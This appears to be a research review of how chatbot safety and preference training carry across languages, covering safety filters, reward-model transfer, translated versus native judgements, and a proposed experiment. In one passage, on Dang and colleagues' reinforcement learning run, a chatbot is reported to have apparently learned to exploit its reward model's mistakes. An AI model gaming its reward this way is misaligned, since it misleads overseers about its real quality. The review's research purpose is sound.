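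The largest SEA-Guard model averaged 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on answers in the SEA-SafeguardBench tests, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for Google's ShieldGemma. Its scores in the Southeast Asian languages were within a point of each other. The smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, nearly matched the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on answers. The same team made the test and the filter, using the same three labels, so some of SEA-Guard's advantage may come from learning the team's definition of harm. Still, the results suggest that a developer can make a filter more sensitive to local harms without collecting hundreds of thousands of human judgements.

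In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha and colleagues (2024), from the research group behind Aya, had native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The speakers labelled each harm as global, meaning that people almost anywhere would recognise it, or local, meaning that it depends on a particular culture or history. The team then trained a chatbot on data built from these prompts, using both good example answers and preference pairs. Harmful answers became less common in the six languages the team tested, with little loss in general quality. A developer using only translated English prompts would have had no local harms to train on and no way to notice that they were missing.

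### Missing judgements or weak pretraining?

Early studies found large gaps in chatbot safety between languages. Deng and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots with 3,150 prompts in ten languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that the chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users had no bad intentions. The XSafety test, from the same year, compared four widely used models in ten languages. All four gave unsafe answers significantly more often outside English, according to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026).

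In *The Language Barrier*, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that harmful and irrelevant answers were both more common in lower-resource languages. They compared models before and after alignment training to test whether the harmful answers arose because developers had collected their safety judgements in English. Training on Anthropic's preference data in high-resource languages made the models safer, but training in lower-resource languages hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle is pretraining, because a model pretrained on little Hausa text learns little from judgements about Hausa answers.

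That conclusion is plausible, but for other languages the experiment relied on translations of Anthropic's English data, and machine translation is worst in the languages with the least text. Training on badly translated pairs might achieve little even in a model that knows the language well. The judgements also came from raters in the United States, so the study can't show what native speakers' judgements would have achieved.

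Meta reached a somewhat different conclusion with Llama 3. It reported that safety knowledge from English did not readily transfer to other languages, so the company needed good safety data in each one. Some languages benefited from safety data in other languages, while some needed more of their own. Narrower safety training, such as training against toxic text, can carry over from English. If pretraining were the only obstacle, more safety data would have helped Meta little. Both findings can be right, however, because Meta's languages all had plenty of text and those Shen and colleagues worried about did not.

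*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured how strongly the internal signals that accompany refusals in English appeared when models were given harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the English signal remained. The models represented literal translations and locally adapted versions of a prompt almost identically (the similarity was at least 0.95 out of a maximum of 1). The paper infers that the models capture the meaning but fail to connect it to refusal, which would mean the problem lies more in safety training than in pretraining.

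But two versions of a prompt could also look alike to a model that understands neither very well. And when the signal is weak, the model may still refuse in some other way or write nonsense instead of giving a harmful answer. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show that unsafe answers are ten times as common.

The filters provide evidence that pretraining plays a role. Tasawong and colleagues told three models to consider the country's norms when judging prompts and answers about local taboos. One was a version of Google's Gemma with extensive extra pretraining on Southeast Asian text. With the instruction, its score on prompts in the region's languages rose by 7.3 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 1.5 and Llama-3.3's by 2.7. Telling a model to respect Thai customs does little if it doesn't know them. The regional model had received no safety training for this task, so the improvement must have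 come from knowledge it already had.

Changing a model after pretraining can also reduce harmful answers. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes a method called Soteria that lowered Llama 3.1's unsafe rate in Bengali from 13% to 8%, and Mistral's in English from 11% to 2%. English is not automatically safe, since Mistral in English was nearly as unsafe before the change as Llama 3.1 in Bengali.

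These findings don't show how the leading developers narrowed the gap. Anthropic's models have had more text, more training and stricter instructions than the models in the 2024 studies, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. Anthropic says it hires workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke harmful behaviour, but its description of this work doesn't include their languages or countries. The low rates in Hindi and Arabic might come from judgements by speakers of those languages, or the model might now understand both languages well enough to apply what it learned from judgements made in English.

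## What English preference training carries over, and what other languages add

Preference training in English makes chatbots better in many other languages, especially those with plenty of text for pretraining. Training in several languages at once usually helps more. But nearly all the experiments behind these findings relied on translated prompts or automated judgements, so they provide little evidence about what native raters would add.

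### The case for English data

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, call English a lingua franca for reward models. They gathered 86,000 comparisons from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a reward model on each version, then tested it on a translated copy of RewardBench, the English test behind M-RewardBench. With both of the small base models they tried, training on the English originals gave higher accuracy than training on the translations:

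| Test language | Llama, trained on translations | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on translations | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English-trained models led by an average of 4.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. Most of this lead came from maths and programming questions, where it averaged 11.7 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other three categories. On ordinary chat in Chinese, the English-trained models trailed those trained on Chinese translations by 14.0 points for Llama and 11.1 for Qwen, and picked the better answer less than 60% of the time.

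The team also used the reward models to train a chatbot. They generated four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They trained the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a reward model during training. In all four languages, pairs picked with the English-trained reward model worked at least as well as pairs picked with the one trained on translated data.

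A reward model trained on English preferences can beat one trained on translations and still be less accurate in other languages than in English. Hong and colleagues also tested ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained only on English preferences. Its accuracy was 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

For the main experiment in *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) used untranslated judgements: people's ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and OpenAssistant volunteers' rankings in English, Spanish and Russian. They trained a reward model in one language and used it to improve a model's answers in another, either by reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

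Tuning a chatbot with a reward model trained on ratings in another language improved its answers in nearly every combination of languages. In the best cases, native or advanced speakers preferred the tuned model's answers to the untuned model's more than 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one trained on ratings in the chatbot's own language, and English was most often the best source.

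Some of what carried over may have been a simple preference for longer answers, which a model can apply to Russian text without knowing Russian. Several of the OpenAssistant reward models were less accurate than a rule that judges answers by length alone. The models' choices matched that rule's on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected by chance given their accuracy.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether English preference training also makes models less toxic in other languages. They used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation to avoid and a harmless one to prefer. The models then continued toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to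 3.9%. For Llama 3, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Llama 3's relative drop was smaller (69%, against 92% for mGPT), probably because the team adjusted less than 2% of its parameters.

The training also made the models' text less fluent by an automatic measure, and usually less varied. The team scored toxicity with an automatic detector and didn't check whether the models had stopped producing insults specific to one culture. English preference pairs can teach a model to avoid slurs and threats, but they contain few remarks that only a Korean would find insulting.

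Li and colleagues point out that English training carries over less well for some other tasks. Earlier studies found that English training gave limited protection against malicious requests in other languages, and that preference training mostly in English made models worse at answering questions in other languages.

### Shared representations inside the model

One explanation for these results is that a multilingual model stores much of what it learns in a form that several languages share. In mGPT, Li and colleagues found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words when active. Several promoted words on the same theme in many languages. When the researchers directly lowered the activity of these 36 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English preference training also made them less active in every language, so it had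 suppressed toxicity partly through neurons shared by all these languages.

Toxicity fell more in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. The researchers measured this similarity by how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's internal representations, and that rate correlated at 0.73 with the drop in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least pretraining text of the 17 languages. This is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that safety training helped little in lower-resource languages.

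Hong and colleagues offer a related explanation for why English works so well as a source language. They gave their reward models the same passages in five languages and compared the internal representations. Training on English kept the representations closest to those of the original base model, while training on Korean made the five versions most alike. The researchers argue that a reward model loses useful distinctions when the versions become too similar. But their Korean data were machine translations, so clumsy text may have caused the loss, rather than Korean itself.

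### Did translation handicap the other languages?

Hong and colleagues compared English judgements in their original wording with the same judgements after machine translation. The experiment shows that translating English preference data can be worse than leaving it in English. It does not show that English judgements are better than Korean ones, because the Korean reward model was not trained on any Korean speakers' preferences.

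Translation probably did the most harm in maths and programming, where one altered symbol can make a correct answer wrong. The Llama model trained on Chinese translations scored 52.6% in that category, barely above guessing. But the test was also translated, which should have helped models trained on similar text.

Wu and colleagues measured the handicap from translation more directly. They used Google Translate to translate the source texts and summaries that people had rated, trained reward models on the translations, and compared them with reward models trained on the originals. Averaged over 30 pairs of languages, answers chosen by the reward models trained on the originals beat the untuned model's answers in 58.8% of comparisons, versus 57.5% for answers chosen by those trained on translations. This difference of 1.3 percentage points is too small to explain Hong and colleagues' results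 in maths and programming, but translation may damage code more than it damages summaries.

Translation also can't explain why some of Wu and colleagues' reward models worked less well than ones from other languages, since people had rated the summaries in the original language. The researchers suspect overfitting. If Turkish raters happened to like several summaries containing the same phrase, for example, a Turkish reward model might score the phrase itself highly, and a chatbot writing Turkish could learn to repeat it. A Spanish reward model wouldn't have this quirk. The direct evidence for this explanation is thin, as simple word counts predicted a reward model's scores only slightly better in its own language (R² = 0.65) than in others (0.63).

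Their result is still the best evidence that a developer doesn't need judgements in every language, at least for summaries. The standards for an accurate, readable summary vary little with where the reader lives. Wu and colleagues expect less to carry over when the right answer depends on culture.

### From one training language to 23

The most thorough experiment on adding languages is by Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started with Aya 23, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters whose developers had given it instruction data in 23 languages but no preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into the other 22 languages and created four training sets:

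- 50,000 prompts in English
- 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese
- about 2,200 prompts in each of the 23 languages, again 50,000 in total
- 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages, or 230,000 in total

The team trained the chatbot on each set with two methods. For DPO, two Cohere models wrote the answers, and Cohere's reward model decided which was better. For reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote its own answers during training and the same reward model scored them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained chatbot's answers with those of the original Aya 23. It could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. The figures in brackets are the win rate minus the loss rate:

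| Training set | Reinforcement learning, all 23 languages | Reinforcement learning, untrained languages | DPO, all 23 languages | DPO, untrained languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.4% (+7.5) | 46.3% (+7.3) | 43.3% (+2.7) | 42.9% (+2.0) |
| 5 languages | 54.4% (+18.6) | 54.9% (+19.4) | 43.8% (+4.7) | 43.3% (+3.8) |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 54.0% (+16.0) | – | 47.0% (+9.9) | – |
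| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 53.4% (+16.4) | – | 50.2% (+11.2) | – |

Preference training on English prompts alone improved the chatbot in the 22 other languages. With reinforcement learning, spreading the same number of prompts over five languages more than doubled the gain. Going from five to 23 languages did not increase the gain on general questions, but it raised the win rate on summaries from 65.1% to 70.7%. With DPO, going from one language to five and from five to 23 each brought an improvement.

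More surprisingly, with reinforcement learning the languages in the five-language set gained no more than those outside it. The average win rate for the five can be worked out from the table:

(23 × 54.4 − 18 × 54.9) / 5 ≈ 52.6%

The win rate in English was 55.5%, which implies an average of about 51.9% in Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. That is slightly lower than the 54.9% in the 18 languages left out of the preference training. Aya 23 may have started out better in those four languages, leaving less room for improvement. Still, adding languages seems to have helped by making the training more general, rather than by teaching the chatbot what speakers of Turkish or Vietnamese like.

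The experiment couldn't have taught the model how preferences differ between speakers of different languages, because the same reward model did all the scoring. The training sets differ in the language of the prompts and answers but not in whose preferences they reflect. The test also avoided questions tied to a culture or place. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the results, agreed with Cohere's reward model on 87.3% of a sample of answers, so the two may share some biases.

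More training on a reward model's scores does not always help, either. In the reinforcement learning run with 230,000 prompts, the chatbot began to get worse after training on half of them. Dang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which may be more common in some languages than others.

English isn't always the best single training language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, reports that training on Swahili raised the average score across 18 languages by 3.9 points, compared with 3.1 for Telugu and 2.1 for English. But with a different reward, training on Swahili or Telugu lowered the average, so the reward mattered more than the language.

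### When the prompt matches the wrong answer

In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues used an English-trained reward model to choose between the chatbot EuroLLM-9B's own answers, then trained it on the resulting pairs in seven Western European languages together. On structured tests, such as reading comprehension, its scores rose slightly in five languages, stayed level in Dutch and fell 1.3 points in Italian. Scores also rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data.

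The benefit was larger when the chatbot wrote freely. Depending on the language, one LLM judge preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original's 53.8% to 58.4% of the time, and another preferred them 51.1% to 56.9% of the time. The method also improved the chatbot in separate runs for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, but no people evaluated the answers in any of these tests.

The study also compared training on English prompts alone with training on prompts translated into the language of the test. Its text and the caption of its results table differ on which languages benefited, but in the figures, scores were higher after training in the test language for German, French, Italian and Dutch, and after training in English for Danish and Spanish. On average, the translated prompts raised scores by 0.85 points and the English ones by 0.38. Without Italian, which had only three tests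 and gave erratic results throughout the study, English would be slightly ahead.

A clearer result came from changing the language of the prompt. When a pair contains answers in two languages, the prompt can match the preferred answer, match the rejected one, or be in a language chosen at random. These are the changes in EuroLLM's scores:

| Test language | Prompt matches preferred answer | Random language | Prompt matches rejected answer |
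|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

Training on pairs in which only the rejected answer was in the prompt's language made the chatbot worse in every language except Italian. If a question and its rejected answer are in French and the preferred answer is in German, the chatbot probably learns to avoid answering French questions in French, however good the German answer is. Developers who mix languages within pairs therefore need to control the prompt's language as well as the quality of the answers.

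### More languages for the judge

Multilingual data can also improve the model that does the judging. *mR3* describes judges trained on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The natural comparison is R3, an earlier judge trained only on English, because both start from the same Qwen3 model. These are the accuracies of the versions with 14 billion parameters:

| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-Eval (18 languages) | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
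|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no extra training | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| R3, English | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| mR3, 72 languages | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |

English training improved the judge on the English test but made it slightly worse on the other three, while multilingual training improved it on all four. The differences are small, and this version of R3 had only 4,000 training examples, so mR3's larger training set may explain part of its lead. Even after multilingual training, the judges were most accurate when both their instructions and their reasoning were in English.

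The team also used mR3 to choose preference pairs to train a 30-billion-parameter chatbot. Across 23 languages, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. With pairs chosen by an NVIDIA judge trained on 13 languages, it rose to 47.0% instead. The NVIDIA judge is more than three times the size of mR3, but its result suggests that covering more languages doesn't by itself make a judge more useful.

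For languages with very little text, English-trained reward models can fail altogether. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated three English preference datasets into four Indian languages and corrected the translations by hand. On the safety dataset, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the better answer 63% of the time in Odia, but only 54% in Bodo, 48% in Manipuri and 44% in Santali, all close to guessing. For a question about how to hotwire a car, the model scored the unsafe answer above the safe one in Bodo, though it ranked the same answers correctly in English and Hindi.

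The team improved these results without retraining the reward model. Before each judgement, a search program added examples of good and bad answers from related languages with more text, such as Hindi and Bengali. Accuracy rose to 64% in Bodo, 68% in Santali, 63% in Manipuri and 78% in Odia. But the search program had been trained on labelled answers in each of the four languages, and it picked separate examples for each answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from the search program distinguishing good answers from bad ones, rather than from the reward model processing Santali better.

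### How developers make multilingual preference data

Developers can get preference data in a new language by hiring people who speak it, translating English comparisons, or having a model judge responses.

NVIDIA hired native or fluent speakers for its multilingual data, and *IndoPref* did the same. Some projects use language professionals. For *Tower+* (2025), a family of translation and chat models, linguists corrected earlier models' translations and compared different translations directly. Like *CAPO*, *Tower+* treated each corrected version as better than the original, so its data also reveal little about which advice or tone people prefer.

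Translating existing data is much cheaper. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) took 3,000 comparisons from the English dataset UltraFeedback and used a GPT-5 model to translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Each translated pair kept its original label, so the preferences are identical in all six languages. GPT-4 had supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so no person had chosen between the answers.

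Keeping the original preference label when translating a pair of answers does no harm if the question is about a sum or a bug in a computer program, but it does harm for the man in Delhi who asked about a wedding gift. If an American rater prefers the answer about the gift registry, translating the pair repeats that mistake in Hindi. The translated dataset counts as Hindi coverage and its coverage ratio improves, although it contains no information about what Hindi speakers want.

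Translation can also change what a model learns about style. In Dang and colleagues' data, each non-English pair had one answer machine-translated from English and one written directly by a stronger multilingual model. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so training on these pairs mostly teaches a chatbot not to write like a translation, which is useful but narrow. The lesson also depends on which model ranks the answers, since GPT-4o tends to favour machine-translated text.

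An LLM judge can at least assess each language's answers separately, and it may know local customs from pretraining. But it can also bring preferences from elsewhere into the data. *Tower+* found that reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 favoured Gemma 2's answers. If Gemma 2 writes Korean advice with American assumptions, a judge built on it will tend to reward those assumptions.

A judge may also be worse at recognizing natural phrasing outside English. *I play of the cello* (2026), whose title copies the French "jouer du violoncelle", tested whether models assign higher probability to a language's own phrasing than to phrasing copied from another language. They generally did in English, but much less consistently in languages such as German, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. The study did not measure verdicts on chatbot answers, so it is only indirect evidence about judges.

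Data that begin with human judgements can still come to reflect a model's preferences. *mR3* includes NVIDIA's human comparisons, but its developers kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B's verdict matched the recorded one under each of three combinations of English and the local language. This filter removes many mistakes, but it would also remove a Korean rater's choice that the model failed to predict because it lacked information about the custom behind that choice, and such choices are the main reason to ask Korean raters.

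### What carries over and what seems to need local raters

English preference training carries over best when the standard for a good answer is the same everywhere. The experiments support this for mathematical and programming answers, summaries, general helpfulness and the avoidance of openly abusive language. The model also needs to know the other language well. In Santali, which it doesn't know well, it guesses at judgements that are obvious in English.

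Local judgement seems most necessary for politeness, customs and harms that outsiders don't recognise. Models can learn some of this from pretraining or reference texts, such as the custom of adding an extra rupee to an Indian wedding gift, but these sources help less with questions on which local people disagree.

Native preference data appear to help with cultural questions. In *CARE* (2025), training on human preferences about cultural topics raised the average score of one model, Swallow-7B, from 3.41 to 3.81, although its score fell in one of five categories. But this compares the model only with its untrained version, so it doesn't show that native judgements were responsible. English judgements on the same questions might have helped as much.

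Most of these experiments also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger models learn more about each language, so English training may carry over further in the chatbots people use in late 2026. But on questions where countries differ, those chatbots may still have learned the wrong preference.

### A direct test of native judgements

To isolate the effect of native preference data, researchers would need to change who makes the judgements and keep everything else the same. Hungarian would be a good first language, because it has plenty of text but no judgements in NVIDIA's dataset. People in Hungary could write 10,000 prompts, half of them on general subjects and half on life in Hungary. A model would write two answers to each, directly in Hungarian, and four groups would judge the same pairs:

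| Judges | What they read | What a difference from people in Hungary would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| People in Hungary | The Hungarian answers | – |
| Fluent Hungarian speakers who grew up abroad | The Hungarian answers | Local knowledge matters |
| English speakers in the United States | Professional translations | Local knowledge, the original wording or both matter |
| An LLM judge | The Hungarian answers | The model doesn't reproduce local preferences |

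The researchers would train one reward model on each group's choices, then use each model to train a separate copy of the same chatbot. New raters in Hungary would compare the chatbots' answers without knowing which was which. If the chatbots did equally well on maths but the one trained on local people's choices gave better advice about a Hungarian funeral, the difference would come from who made the choices used in training.

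The test would have to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one chatbot 55% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 784 comparisons

for each type of question, ignoring ties. With the 200 prompts per language that Dang and colleagues used, a test could reliably detect only a preference of about 60%. The researchers should also split the raters in Hungary into two random groups and train a chatbot on each. If those two chatbots differ as much as the Hungarian and American ones, the apparent effect of nationality is probably noise.

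The Hungarians and Americans would probably agree on most pairs. If they agreed on 90%, only 1,000 of the 10,000 labels would differ, and the reward models might be almost the same. That result would be useful for general questions, but the local half of the prompts should include enough subjects on which they are likely to disagree.

Repeating the experiment with 500, 2,000 and 10,000 judgements would show how many a developer needs to buy. Repeating it in Swahili would help to distinguish the effects of too few judgements from those of weak pretraining. If local judgements improved the chatbot in Hungarian but not in Swahili, the developer would probably need to pretrain it on more Swahili text first.
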